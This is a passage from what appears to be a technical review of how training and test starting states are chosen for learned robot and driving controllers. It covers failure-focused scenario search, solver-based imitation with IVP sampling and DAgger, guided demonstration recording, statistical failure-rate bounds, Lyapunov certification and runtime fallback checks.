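The gains are large and similar for four quite different controllers, but the test is weak. Its scenes come from the three methods being compared, including SPHINX, and the paper does not explain whether it kept them out of training. No experiment removes only the diagnosis, so the improvement may come from better scenario writing in general. Do and colleagues also give a vehicle forced to drive the wrong way into oncoming traffic as an example of a scenario the filter should exclude, yet wrong-way drivers are one of the five kinds of test scene.

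### Do repairs carry over to other starts?

CounterPlay provides the best evidence that practising on failures makes a controller better in general, not just at the failures it practised. The training scenes were separate from the test tasks, yet the controller completed 46% of the interactive tasks on which it had previously run out of time, compared with 5% after further ordinary training. The improvement did not depend on familiar traffic either, since the gain in score over ordinary training was larger among cars that replayed recorded human driving (10.0 points) than among cautious cars controlled by the original network (5.7 points).

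AuxSS's results from unfamiliar starts suggest the same, though only within its one maze. SPHINX's results cannot settle the question, because success on scenes like those in training might be memorisation. As Wei and colleagues acknowledge, CounterPlay can repair a failure only if one of its five hand-chosen styles happens to solve it.

### Does training on failures harm ordinary performance?

So and colleagues compared their method with robust adversarial reinforcement learning, in which an adversary learns to choose the most difficult conditions. In three of five tasks, the adversarial method came second in making difficult starts safe. But relative to training from random starts, it consistently lost more of the easy starts than any other method did. So and colleagues attribute this loss to unstable training, so impossible starts may not be the only cause.

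After CounterPlay, the controller fails on few of the tasks it could already complete. Out of 100 interactive tasks, the original controller completes about 68. After CounterPlay, it fails on about three of those and completes about 14 others. Further ordinary training also makes it fail on two or three, so the focus on failures can explain only part of the loss. On the randomly chosen tasks, the controller loses about two and gains about 15 after CounterPlay, while it loses fewer than one after ordinary training. Do and colleagues give no score for ordinary driving, so their results can't show whether SPHINX harms it.

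The way a controller drives can also change in ways that its success rate doesn't measure. In Koprulu and colleagues' experiments, controllers trained on selected scenes reached their goals more efficiently than those trained on uniformly sampled scenes, but their driving was less like human driving on measures related to the road layout.

The usual remedy is to keep ordinary starts in the mixture, as Kakade and Langford proposed for broad starts. Rutherford and colleagues draw half of their training mazes at random by default. In CounterPlay, ordinary driving makes up 73% of the additional transitions. So and colleagues also bring back solvable starts from which the controller has begun to fail. Without this rehearsal, training on a driving task was less stable and the controller began to fail from more of the easy starts.

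But mixing is not always better. Koprulu and colleagues point out that Robust PLR, an earlier method for choosing training tasks, runs new random tasks only to score them and trains only on those it selects. Its developers reported that this improved performance on unfamiliar tasks. Koprulu and colleagues did not test whether it would also work for driving.

### Failures outside the simulator

A search can find only the failures that its simulator can produce. In Koprulu and colleagues' program, every episode begins from positions and speeds that Waymo recorded. New conflicts can develop once the controller drives the cars, but no episode starts in a dangerous situation that is missing from the recordings. Koprulu and colleagues suggest altering the vehicles' starting positions and speeds, which would require checking that the altered scene is still drivable. SPHINX generates new scenes but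 is still limited by its simulator's physics.

The opposite error is to train the controller on situations that cannot occur on a road. Do and colleagues warn that this may happen when a program rewarded for causing failures exploits loopholes in the simulator. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) describes the general problem as a reality gap, in which a controller may do worse in use than in simulation because the simulator only imitates the world. The gap was large in OmniReset's drawer task.

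Nobody has yet measured this gap for starts chosen by failure. Koprulu, Wei, Do and their colleagues all tested their controllers in simulation. A first check could be done without dangerous driving, by comparing the failures a search finds with those in accident reports or test-vehicle logs.

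## Choosing starts for controllers that copy an expert or a solver

A controller that learns by copying needs correct actions to copy, and somebody or something has to produce them from every chosen start. If engineers have a good mathematical model of the machine, an optimal-control solver can do this. It computes the cheapest sequence of actions from one given state, but that sequence is of little use if the machine is in a different state. Engineers therefore run the solver from many starts and train a network to reproduce its actions:

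$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\bigl\|u_{i,j}-\hat u_\theta(t_{i,j},x_{i,j})\bigr\|^2$$

Here $M$ is the number of solved paths, $N$ is the number of points taken from each, $u_{i,j}$ is the solver's action at time $t_{i,j}$ in state $x_{i,j}$, and $\hat u_\theta$ is the network. Zhang, Long and colleagues (2025) report in *Progressive Optimal Path Sampling for Closed-Loop Optimal Control Design* that running the solver takes most of the computing time, so the choice of starts matters.

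### How a close copy drifts away

As with human demonstrations, a network that closely fits the solver's paths may still control the system poorly. A slightly wrong action takes the system off the path, where the network has less data and tends to make a larger error. Late in the run, the system may be in states unlike any in the training data.

A learned controller can drift from the solver's paths even when it starts from the states used in training. Zhang and colleagues trained a network to land a simulated quadcopter within 16 time units, using solver paths from 500 random starts. When they ran the network from those same starts, the quadcopter moved farther from the solver's paths as the flight went on. One example flight had a cost of 3,296, compared with the best possible cost of 6.3.

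### Solving again from where the controller ends up

Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to run the learned controller for part of the task and then solve again from the states it has reached. The 2022 version of their paper calls this initial-value-problem (IVP) enhanced sampling. An initial value problem here means computing where the system goes from a given start under a given controller. The engineer picks a few times $t_1<t_2<\dots$ during the run, and the program proceeds as follows:

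1. Draw starts from the deployment distribution, solve from each of them to the end of the task, and train a first network.
2. Run the network from the same starts and stop at $t_1$.
3. Solve from the states it has reached to the end of the task. Replace the training data after $t_1$ with these new paths and keep the data before $t_1$.
4. Train a new network and repeat from step 2 with the next chosen time.

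The program collects states from $t_2$ only once control up to $t_1$ is good. A poor controller would reach states at $t_2$ that a better one never visits, and solving from them would waste effort.

#### What the theory proves

Zhang and colleagues analyse a linear quadratic problem with one state variable, whose rate of change equals the action. The cost is the average squared action plus the squared final state. A linear controller would learn this problem perfectly from exact data, so they add an error to the solver to imitate the errors of a neural network. On each path, the action is wrong by a constant $\varepsilon Z$, where $Z$ is random with mean $m$ and variance $\sigma^2$.

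Over a run of length $T$, a constant error in the action moves the state farther off course the longer it lasts, and a controller that copies such paths inherits the drift. If the program solves again after every unit of time, no error in the retained data has had more than one unit to build up. With $NT$ solver paths for each method, the expected costs above the optimum $J^*$ are

$$\mathbb E J_{\text{plain}}-J^*=(T^2+1)\Bigl(m^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{NT}\Bigr)\varepsilon^2,\qquad \mathbb E J_{\text{IVP}}-J^*\le 3\Bigl(m^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\Bigr)\varepsilon^2$$

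With $\varepsilon=m=0.1$, $\sigma^2=1$, $N=100$ and $T=100$, the cost of plain copying is 1.01 above the optimum, and that of IVP sampling is at most 0.0006 above it. The advantage of IVP sampling grows in proportion to $T^2$ when the solver's errors share a direction, but only in proportion to $T$ when they average out to zero ($m=0$).

The theorem covers only this one-dimensional problem. It also assumes a new round of solving and training for every unit of time, so a longer task needs more rounds. In the experiments, three rounds were usually enough.

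### Difficult starts or later starts

Other researchers had blamed poor copies on the network learning badly from difficult starts, and proposed solving from more of those starts. Zhang and colleagues compared three rules for choosing them with IVP sampling on the quadcopter. The first rule favours starts where the lowest achievable cost changes steeply with the state, which for this problem are the starts that need large actions. The second favours starts from which the current controller incurs a high cost. The third favours starts where a network's prediction of the lowest achievable cost is least accurate.

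Each rule began with the same 500 random starts and added 1,000 more, each the better of two random candidates. The table shows the controller's cost divided by the solver's, averaged over five repetitions with 200 test starts each. The test starts came from the same distribution as the training starts.

| Where the last 1,000 solver paths began | Mean cost ratio | 90th percentile | Solver runs in total |
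|---|---|---|---|
| Random starts | 2.15 | 3.18 | 1,500 |
| Starts with high cost under the current controller | 1.94 | 2.97 | 1,500 |
| Starts that need large actions | 1.75 | 2.39 | 1,500 |
| Starts with badly predicted cost | 1.45 | 1.93 | 2,500 |
| States reached at times 10 and 14 (IVP sampling) | 1.17 | 1.22 | 1,500 |

After the first 500 paths the ratio was 16.43, so more data from random starts alone removed most of the excess cost. Choosing difficult starts helped further, but IVP sampling did best. It also needed the least computation, because its paths cover half as much time in total as 1,500 full-length paths. A path that begins at time 14, for example, covers only the last two time units.

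With a single restart time, adding 500 short paths from time 14 gave a ratio of 1.36, better than any of the difficult-start rules achieved with 1,000 additional full-length paths. Those rules might do better with stronger selection, since choosing between two candidates selects only mildly. But they would still take starts only from the beginning of the flight, and the drift develops later.

The second test used a simulated seven-joint arm that had to reach a target pose in 0.8 seconds. Each joint started within 0.01 radians of its usual angle. Zhang and colleagues capped the cost ratio at 2 for each run. Plain copying averaged 1.92 with 300 solver paths and 1.89 with 900, while IVP sampling with 300 paths gave ratios of 1.07 to 1.15, depending on the restart times. More starts from such a small region evidently could not correct a drift that took the arm out of it.

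IVP sampling assumes that the best path from each start is unique. If a pendulum can swing up equally well to the left or the right, a network trained on both solutions may average them and swing up in neither direction. The method also requires an accurate model of the machine and good sensors. With random errors of up to 0.001 in the measured joint angles and speeds, the arm's best controller kept the cost ratio below 2 in only a little over 60% of runs.

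### DAgger and its relatives

The best-known remedy for drift is DAgger (dataset aggregation), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011. The learner runs the task, an expert gives the correct action for each state the learner visits, and the program adds these examples to the training data and retrains the learner. With each round, more of the training data comes from states that the learner reaches.

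The original DAgger suits an expert who can easily name one action at a time. A solver must compute a whole path to find a single action, so it makes sense to use the whole path and solve at only a few times. Zhang and colleagues adapted DAgger to do this. Their version runs the first controller to the end of the task and solves from the states at all the chosen times at once, whereas IVP sampling retrains the controller before moving on to a later time.

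The difference between DAgger and IVP sampling matters only when the first controller is poor. On the quadcopter with 500 starts, DAgger reached a cost ratio of 1.19 and IVP sampling 1.17. With 300 starts, DAgger's ratio rose to 1.50 and IVP sampling's to 1.34. On the arm task, DAgger did slightly better than IVP sampling, with a ratio of 1.05.

When the arm had to move farther, IVP sampling averaged 1.36 over five training runs, while DAgger averaged 1.63 or 1.85 depending on the restart times. Another round of DAgger, with 400 more solver paths, worsened the 1.85 result to 1.93. This supports the idea that solving from a poor controller's late states can do harm. IVP sampling was not reliable on this task either. Its best run reached 1.02, but the other four averaged about 1.45.

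In 2016, Montgomery and colleagues had already drawn starts at random and run the neural network itself during training, instead of the separate controllers optimised for each start, so the data came from states that the network reached. They reported better generalisation than with earlier versions of guided policy search, the method they extended. Their version learns its models of the motion from the runs, so it doesn't need an accurate model in advance.

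### Zelch's rules for a robot arm

Zhang and colleagues restart every run at the same few times. *Start State Selection for Control Policy Learning from Optimal Trajectories* (Zelch, Peters and von Stryk, 2023) instead places one new start at a time, anywhere along or near the existing paths. The controlled machine is a simulated industrial arm that uses three of its joints to move between two poses in about half a second. The controller is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that also estimates its uncertainty in each state.

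Four rules take turns to propose the next start:

- **Solver sensitivities.** The solver calculates how much the total cost would change if the arm were slightly off the path. Where this effect, called the co-state, is large, the rule places a start beside the path. This rule comes from the group's earlier work.
- **Sensitivity of the motion.** The program shifts the state slightly at points along the path and simulates a short stretch. It places new starts just before the point where small shifts grow most.
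- **Gap between trajectories.** The program runs the learned controller from an old start and compares the result with the solver's path. It places a start where the gap between them begins to grow.
- **Even coverage.** A Halton sequence, which spreads points more evenly than random numbers do, supplies starts around the usual initial pose.

The first three rules each produce a list of candidates, and the program picks the candidate where the Gaussian process is least certain. After 30 solver paths, Zelch and colleagues tested the controller from 300 starts at increasing distances from the usual one. To find out what each rule added, they also trained controllers without it. Zelch repeated the test in a doctoral thesis, *Iterative Synthesis of Extremal Fields for Near-Optimal Feedback Control of Robotic Systems* (2024), with changed versions of two rules and a stricter definition of success.

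| Rule left out | Result in 2023 | Result in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Co-states | Arm ended farthest from the target | Considerably fewer successes |
| Sensitivity of the motion | Far fewer successes | Somewhat fewer successes, better timing |
| Gap between trajectories | Closest to the target, nearly optimal timing | Average number of successes, slower movements |
| Even coverage | Most successes, but very slow movements | Worst on every measure |

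The results of the two tests differ too much to rank the rules. Leaving out the even-coverage rule produced the most successes in one test and the fewest in the other. Only the co-state rule was clearly useful in both. One reason the results are unstable is that 53 of the 55 failures examined in the thesis occurred because the arm exceeded a position or speed limit. When Zelch removed the limits, success rates were nearly the same whichever rule was left out, except for the even-coverage rule. Every test kept the choice by uncertainty, so the tests do not show how much it contributed.

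The comparison with simple sampling is also mixed. Zelch trained another controller from 30 starts spread around the usual start by Latin hypercube sampling, a standard way to cover many dimensions evenly. This controller succeeded very often from starts near the usual one but less often from starts farther away, and it stopped considerably farther from the target than the controller trained with all four rules. The rules seem to have widened the range of usable starts and improved precision, without improving success near the usual start.

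### Choosing scenes for people to record

If a person provides the demonstrations, each start requires time to arrange the scene and perform the task. People also tend to repeat the same setups. For this reason, the operator in *Benchmarking Affordance Generalization with BusyBox* (2026), a study of robots that operate switches, sliders and wires, followed a script for setting up each scene, with instructions such as rotating the robot about ten degrees. A script can also vary each part of the scene separately, which avoids the link between arm pose and apple position that Jung and Park found in their recordings.

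*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) found that adding environments and objects was far more effective than adding demonstrations in the same ones. Fifty demonstrations in each of 32 environments, with one object per environment, were enough for about 90% success with new objects in new environments. The environments differed in much more than the starting state, so the result supports variety in general, not varied starting states specifically.

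*EgoGuide* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing the choice of starts. People recorded demonstrations with a handheld gripper while wearing a headset. Before each recording, the headset showed how unusual the current hand position and camera views were compared with the existing recordings, so the person could rearrange the scene or move the hand. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on equal numbers of guided and unguided demonstrations, then ran 20 trials with each resulting controller in a different room.

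| Task | Recording | 100 demonstrations, % | 200, % | 300, % | 400, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cube in a box | Unguided | 25 | 40 | 50 | 70 |
| | Guided | 30 | 65 | 95 | 100 |
| Sort two peppers | Unguided | 0 | 10 | 15 | 50 |
| | Guided | 0 | 50 | 60 | 75 |
| Store garlic in a drawer | Unguided | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Guided | 0 | 15 | 35 | 50 |

Guidance raised success considerably with 200 or more demonstrations but made little difference with 100. On the pepper task, 200 guided demonstrations worked as well as 400 unguided ones. Each trial is worth five points, so small differences mean little, but the pattern holds across all three tasks. EgoGuide also encourages recordings that begin in the middle of a task, which may account for part of the gain.

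#### Returning to failures

Ankile, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Mulligan*, use the robot's failures to decide which scenes to record next. One of their controllers succeeded 86% of the time, and 95% of its failures came from a quarter of the starting states. If an operator keeps choosing scenes uniformly, most of the extra work goes into scenes the robot already handles.

Mulligan begins with demonstrations from evenly spaced starts. After each round of training, the operator returns to some of the starts from which the robot has just failed, and the other starts for the next round are those farthest from any used so far. The robot attempts the task from each start, and the operator takes over when it goes wrong. If the mistake was large, the operator also resets the scene and demonstrates the whole task correctly, because a correction shows only how to recover. The operator can show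 a solution from almost any start, so Mulligan doesn't have to avoid starts that are still too hard for the controller, as reinforcement learning often does.

Ankile and colleagues compared Mulligan with uniformly chosen starts on three real tasks, using the same number of recorded episodes for each method. Both methods used corrections in the states the robot reached, as in DAgger. The final version of Mulligan adds a critic that picks the most promising of several movements the controller proposes.

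| Task | Uniform starts, all rounds, % | Mulligan, all rounds, % | Uniform starts, last round, % | Mulligan, last round, % | Mulligan with critic, last round, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a marker | 34.3 | 46.0 | 42 | 64 | 76 |
| Put a nut on a peg | 40.6 | 51.4 | 62 | 70 | 72 |
| Route a cable | 11.0 | 17.0 | 18 | 28 | 34 |

The gains over all rounds are statistically significant on each task. In the last round, without the critic, only the gain on the marker task is significant. Choosing the starts therefore helps even when the robot already learns from its own mistakes, although the full demonstrations may account for part of the gain.

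A simulated test with a square nut measured these parts separately. After one more round of recording, success was 85.7% with uniform starts, 89.6% with evenly spaced ones, 92.7% when the program also returned to failures, and 93.5% with full demonstrations. More than half of the improvement from choosing starts came from spacing them evenly, which requires no information about failures.

#### Varied scenes, not varied methods

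Demonstrations can also vary in how the task is performed from the same scene, but this kind of variety is less reliably useful. *DiscoDemo* (2026), which generates demonstrations automatically, found that success was more closely associated with how much the whole dataset covered than with the number of different solutions from one scene. When the generator put more weight on different solutions, success first rose and then fell.

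*Geometric Entropy* (2026) found a similar peak for the variety of movement paths. If all demonstrations follow nearly the same path, they give the controller little guidance when a test starts elsewhere. If the paths differ too much, the examples conflict, as they do for a network trained on both ways to swing up a pendulum. A larger set of demonstrations already covers more starts, so extra variety in the paths helps less but still creates ambiguity. An engineer should therefore vary the scene first and keep the method fairly consistent.

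### When the trouble comes later in the run

Better starts at the beginning of a task help mainly with its early part. Ankile and colleagues examined the marker and nut tasks in two stages. Mulligan's starts improved grasping in the early rounds, but uniform starts caught up once there was enough data. The critic helped mostly with insertion, where the robot must be accurate to about a millimetre. A different object position changes how the arm approaches and grasps the object, but much of that variation may be gone by the time the robot inserts it.

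Zelch's arm also had trouble with late disturbances. When a simulated push displaced the joints 0.2 seconds into the movement, the controller handled small displacements, but its success rate dropped considerably above 0.1 radians. Displacements seemed to do more harm near the target than at the start. The controller failed completely when a displaced start was combined with a push during the movement.

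One remedy is to record or solve from later states, as IVP sampling does. People can do the same without a solver. In EgoGuide, they can start recording at any stage of the task that the existing data cover poorly. For some episodes in *mimic-one* (2025), a system for training robot hands, the operator first puts the robot and the objects into a failure state and then demonstrates from there.

Near the target, even this may use data inefficiently. In Zelch's experiments with a simulated pendulum, the solver's paths all approached the target through a narrow region, so the data contained few of the surrounding states. The arm's training data also became sparse close to the target, which made it hard for the learned controller to settle there precisely. Adding short paths around the target becomes impractical as the number of joints grows. Zelch instead switched to a conventional linear controller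 for the last stretch. This reduced the final error by about four fifths, but the linear controller was slow and took about 85% of the total movement time.

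## What tests from sampled starts can guarantee in use

Tests from random starts can put an upper limit on a trained controller's failure rate, however its training starts were chosen. The limit holds only for the distribution that supplied the test starts. Mathematical proofs can cover every start in a region, but so far only for systems with few state variables.

### 300 successes out of 300

Suppose an engineer runs a finished controller once from each of 300 new starts, drawn independently from the distribution expected in use, and every run succeeds. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this result is

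$$(1-p)^{300}$$

A controller that fails 1% of the time has a 4.9% chance of passing the test, and one that fails more often has a lower chance. Statisticians therefore say that a pass gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. For $n$ successes in a row, this limit is roughly $3/n$, so 3,000 successes lower it to 0.1%.

*Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) extends the calculation to tests with some failures. For example, three failures in 300 runs raise the limit to about 2.6%. The limit depends only on the results and the chosen confidence, so a robot hand with 20 joints needs no more tests than a pendulum. But many robot experiments are too small to support a strong claim. Xu and colleagues' best controller for putting a cube in a box succeeded in all 20 trials, which is still consistent with a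 failure rate of up to 14%.

The limit is also an average over starts, so a controller that fails every time from one particular start can meet it if that start is rare enough. A machine that meets the limit could still fail twice a day if it starts 200 times a day.

### What breaks the guarantee

Training adjusts a controller until it succeeds from its training starting states, so it can pass a test on those states however often it fails from others. For example, Razin and colleagues' quadcopter controller succeeded from every training state but fell when started from a new one.

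**Testing many controllers and keeping the best.** If 20 controllers each fail 1% of the time, there is a 63% chance that at least one will pass all 300 tests. Vincent and colleagues show that choosing a controller this way requires a statistical correction. A simple correction divides the permitted 5% error among the 20 controllers, so each needs about 600 failure-free runs instead of 300. Repairing a controller after a failure and repeating the same 300 tests causes a similar problem, because the test starts have then become training starts.

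A program that searches for failures picks each start based on earlier results, so its starts are not independent draws from the deployment distribution. Even if the search finds no failures, the engineer still has no estimate of the failure rate. Stopping a test as soon as the results look good also invalidates the simple calculation. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024) suggests confidence sequences, a statistical method for tests whose length is not fixed in advance.

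**A changed distribution.** Let $F(s)$ be the chance of failure from start $s$, and suppose that deployment makes some starts up to 20 times likelier than they were in the test. Then

$$\sum_s\rho_{\text{use}}(s)F(s)\le 20\sum_s\rho_{\text{test}}(s)F(s)\le 20\times1\%=20\%$$

In the worst case, all the failures lie in the starts that have become more common. Bringing the limit back to 1% takes about 6,000 failure-free runs. If deployment includes starts the test could not have drawn, the ratio is infinite and the test gives no limit, as with the mismatch ratio in training.

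Guarantees from tests in a simulator also require its dynamics to match the real ones. On OmniReset's drawer task, the real robot did far worse than the simulated one, so a limit calculated from the simulated runs would have been badly wrong. Vincent and colleagues derive limits that still hold under a given amount of mismatch, but the engineer has to specify that amount.

### The scenario approach: designing and certifying with the same starts

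Setting aside 300 starts for testing takes a lot of work if a person has to reset a robot for each one. Campi, Garatti and colleagues have developed the scenario approach since the mid-2000s to avoid this. The engineer designs a controller from a random sample of situations (scenarios) and uses the same sample to calculate a limit on its failure rate. *Online Complexity Estimation for Repetitive Scenario Design* (2025) gives the example of choosing the shortest path that avoids the obstacles in all their sampled positions.

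The limit depends on how many scenarios determined the design. Suppose a car always brakes with the same force, and the engineer picks the smallest force that stops it in time from each of 300 sampled distances to a lorry. The shortest distance alone determines that force, so removing the other 299 from the sample would not change the design. Those 299 therefore act almost like fresh tests.

Carè, Campi and Garatti (2026), in *Scenario Approach with Post-Design Certification of User-Specified Properties*, state the conditions for the current version. The scenarios must be independent draws from one distribution, which nobody needs to know. The design procedure must also behave consistently:

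- The order of the scenarios makes no difference.
- Adding scenarios that the design already handles leaves it unchanged.
- Adding a scenario that it does not handle changes it.

The complexity $k$ is the smallest number of scenarios that would have produced the same design and from which none could be removed without changing it. With $N$ scenarios and confidence $1-\beta$, the failure rate is at most $1-t$, where $t$ is the solution between 0 and 1 of

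$$\sum_{j=k}^{N-1}\frac{\binom{j}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}\;t^{\,j-N}=\frac{N}{\beta}$$

Solving this for 95% confidence gives the following limits.

| Scenarios that determine the design | Limit with 300 scenarios, % | Limit with 3,000 scenarios, % |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 4.6 | 0.47 |
| 20 | 11.6 | 1.2 |

Carè and colleagues also show how to certify a property that was not considered in the design. Suppose five of 300 starts determine a robot controller that always finishes within ten seconds, and the engineer later wants to know how often it takes more than five seconds. If it takes that long from 15 of the other starts and from none of those five, the complexity is at most 20, and the upper limit on how often this happens is 11.6%.

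*On the connection between compression learning and scenario based optimization* (2014) describes the classical theory's convexity condition, which rules out most neural networks. The newer theory drops this condition, but ordinary network training still violates the consistency rules, because adding a start from which the controller already succeeds changes the parameters slightly.

*Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues, 2025) gets around this by adding hard starts during training. The program draws a pool of starts at random and trains a controller on a few of them. It then adds the start in the pool that the controller handles worst, retrains, and repeats until the controller handles all the remaining starts. Picking hard starts is legitimate here because the pool was drawn at random beforehand, and the guarantee gets weaker with every start the program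 picks.

### Proving success from a whole region

A limit on the failure rate does not show which starts fail. For some systems, engineers can instead prove that a controller succeeds from every start in a region. This region is usually only part of the region of attraction, which is the set of all starts from which the controller brings the system to its target.

The standard tool is a Lyapunov function, which works like the energy of a ball rolling in a bowl with friction. It assigns a number $V(x)$ to every state. The number is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step:

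$$V(x_{h+1})<V(x_h)$$

If this holds throughout some area, the engineer looks for a level $c$ such that all states with $V(x)<c$ lie inside that area. A system that starts below this level stays below it, so it remains in the area and keeps approaching the target.

Suppose a system with its controller follows $x_{h+1}=(x_h+x_h^3)/2$. The function $V(x)=x^2$ decreases at every $x$ between −1 and 1 except the target, zero, so every start in that range succeeds. From 1.005, the state grows without limit. If an engineer draws 300 test starts uniformly at random between −1.005 and 1.005, there is a 22% chance that all of them succeed and the test misses the boundary.

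#### Training against a verifier

For a neural network controller nobody can write down a suitable $V$ by inspection, so researchers train a second network to represent it. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, do this in four steps:

1. Train the controller to copy an LQR controller designed for the dynamics near the target.
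2. Hold the controller fixed and train the Lyapunov network. Every ten rounds, search for states where $V$ rises and add them to the training data.
3. Train both networks together, with the same search.
4. Divide the region into boxes and calculate an upper limit on the change in $V$ within each. If every limit is negative, the proof is complete. Otherwise, add the violating states to the training data and go back to step 3.

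The violating states are called counterexamples. The controller may still succeed from a counterexample, because $V$ might rise for one step on the way to the target. Training can then correct the Lyapunov network instead of the controller.

Ledesma Martin and Pauli leave out a small zone around the target, where $V$ falls too little per step for the calculation to confirm the decrease. Under some further conditions, they prove that the system gets close to the target and stays there, but not that it settles exactly at the target. They tested the method on a pendulum and a path-tracking vehicle, each with two state variables.

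#### How far the proofs reach

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) proved such regions in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*. The hardest system they proved one for was a cartpole with four state variables. Its region had an average volume of 306, about the same as a box 4.2 units wide in each variable, with distances in metres and angles in radians. The best earlier method in their comparison reached a volume of 0.93. Training took about two hours and verification took 21.

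Whether training led to a proof depended on how the training states were chosen. The region fills less than 1% of the box from which training draws its states, so random draws almost always land outside the region. Li and colleagues instead take one batch from inside the current estimate of the region and another from outside, and enlarge the box as successful runs travel farther. All five training runs led to a proof with this method, and none did with random draws.

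| System | State variables | What Li and colleagues established | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum with a strong motor | 2 | Every start in the region reaches a small zone around the target | 4 seconds |
| Cartpole | 4 | The same | 21 hours |
| Quadcopter in a vertical plane | 6 | A system that starts in a certain set never leaves it | 58 hours |
| Quadcopter in three dimensions | 12 | More than a million sampled runs all reached the target | No proof |

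By the $3/n$ rule, a million independent successes imply a failure rate below 0.0003% for the full quadcopter on starts drawn in the same way. Sampling can therefore give a very strong result when a proof is infeasible, but it cannot rule out a small set of starts from which the controller fails.

Verifiers can only handle systems of limited size, for two reasons. They split the region into smaller and smaller boxes, and with twelve variables, dividing each range into four already makes 16.8 million boxes. They also calculate the worst case in each box as if linked quantities varied independently, which makes the bounds too cautious, particularly where the formulas multiply many terms together, and forces further splitting. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) reports that existing verifiers ran out of time or memory on some of its systems.

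Proving a different property can take less computing time. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026) trained and certified a controller for a quadcopter with ten state variables in 644 seconds on a desktop computer. The certified region spans 20 metres in each direction, speeds of up to 5 metres per second and tilts of up to 22.5 degrees. The proof shows that paths inside this region draw closer together over time, but not that the drone stays inside it, and in simulation some flights left the region before returning. The proof also places no limit on the control commands, so a real drone may be unable to carry them out.

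Language models have begun to help search for certificates. In *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026), a model proposes a formula for the certificate and, where needed, for the controller. Automated solvers or the proof checker Lean then test every condition, and counterexamples go back to the model. The system verified 81 of 105 problems without excluding a zone around the target or relaxing any condition, compared with 63 when the model had only one attempt. However, its controllers are short formulas, and it verifies whatever region the formula yields without trying to enlarge it.

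All these proofs are about a mathematical model of the machine, so a heavier load or a worn motor can invalidate them even if the start lies well inside the certified region.

### Bringing the start to the controller

If a controller works only from familiar starts, the robot can sometimes create one. Tang and colleagues' assembly robot already did this by moving each part to a position from which insertion usually succeeded. *Prepare Before You Act* (Dai, Keyser and Losey, 2025) applies the idea to whole scenes. With its method, ReSET, a robot arm pushes a box aside before reaching for the cup behind it, or turns a screwdriver to an easier angle before picking it up.

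ReSET uses videos of people tidying the scene to learn what to rearrange. One network scores how ready the scene is, on the assumption that later frames of a video show simpler scenes than earlier ones. If the scene is not ready, a second network predicts how a person would move the objects. A third turns that prediction into a command to lift, push, pull or rotate an object. The robot checks the score again after each move and starts the task once the scene looks familiar.

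Dai and colleagues tested ReSET on four real-world tasks with 15 scenes each, about 80% of which differed from the training scenes. With 20 robot demonstrations per task, ReSET succeeded more often on every task than both the same controller without rearrangement and a fine-tuned π0. To match ReSET, the controller alone needed at least 70 demonstrations, which took more than an hour to record. ReSET also needed about ten minutes of human video per task and 20 minutes of general robot practice. The tests are small, and even 15 successes in 15 random scenes would be compatible with a true failure rate of 18%.

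The paper also offers a theoretical argument. It bounds the gap between a controller's average error on new states and its error on the training states by a quantity proportional to

$$\frac{B}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}$$

where $n$ is the number of training samples, $B$ limits the size of the parameters, and $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$ is the sum of the variances of the state variables. If rearranging the scene cuts every variance to a quarter, the bound halves.

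The argument assumes that the learned function is linear, that rearrangement acts linearly on the state, and that the states average to zero. These assumptions don't hold for a neural network viewing a table after a robot has removed a box. The zero-average assumption matters most for unseen starts, because variance measures how spread out the scenes are, not how familiar they are. A robot that always put the cup in the same unfamiliar place would reduce the variance and gain nothing. Dai and colleagues give a similar example, in which the robot always places the target at the same spot behind the box, hidden from the camera. Lowering the upper bound on the gap also doesn't prove that the actual gap is smaller.

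Rearrangement can fail too, since it starts from scenes unlike those in the main controller's training. An engineer can account for these failures by testing the two stages together as one controller, from newly sampled starts, and applying the ordinary sampling limit to the result. Rearrangement requires time and a safe way to intervene, so it is more suitable for handling objects on a table than for controlling a skidding car.

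### Handing over to a fallback controller

A runtime check switches to a simpler, safer controller when the current state is too different from those the learned controller was trained on or certified for. If the engineer has a certified region, the check only has to calculate $V(x)$ and test whether it is below $c$. Camera-based controllers have no such region, so the check has to estimate how similar the current state is to the training states.

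*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) presents FIPER, which predicts failure when it detects several unfamiliar images in a row together with high uncertainty about the next action. To measure familiarity, FIPER trains one network to reproduce the outputs of a second, random network on images from successful runs. The trained network does this poorly on images unlike those, so a large error indicates an unfamiliar image. FIPER needs only a few successful runs for calibration and no examples of failure. But a controller can succeed from an unfamiliar start, so a cautious threshold will also stop some runs that would have succeeded.

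The check in *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (2026) predicts failure more directly. It switches a walking humanoid to a balancing controller when the robot seems unable to recover or when the prediction is very uncertain. The check predicted every fall. Under the strongest disturbances, confident warnings came an average of 0.58 seconds before the robot's torso hit the ground.

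The fallback controller starts from the state at handover, so it needs its own tests or certified region. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025) points out that the usual fallback may be dangerous in an unfamiliar situation, for example if it sends the robot to a roof that is on fire. Handing over early gives the fallback easier starts but interrupts more runs that would have gone well.

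A threshold calibrated on one controller's runs may not hold after an update, because the new controller takes the system along different paths (*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, 2026).

### Finding out which starts to expect

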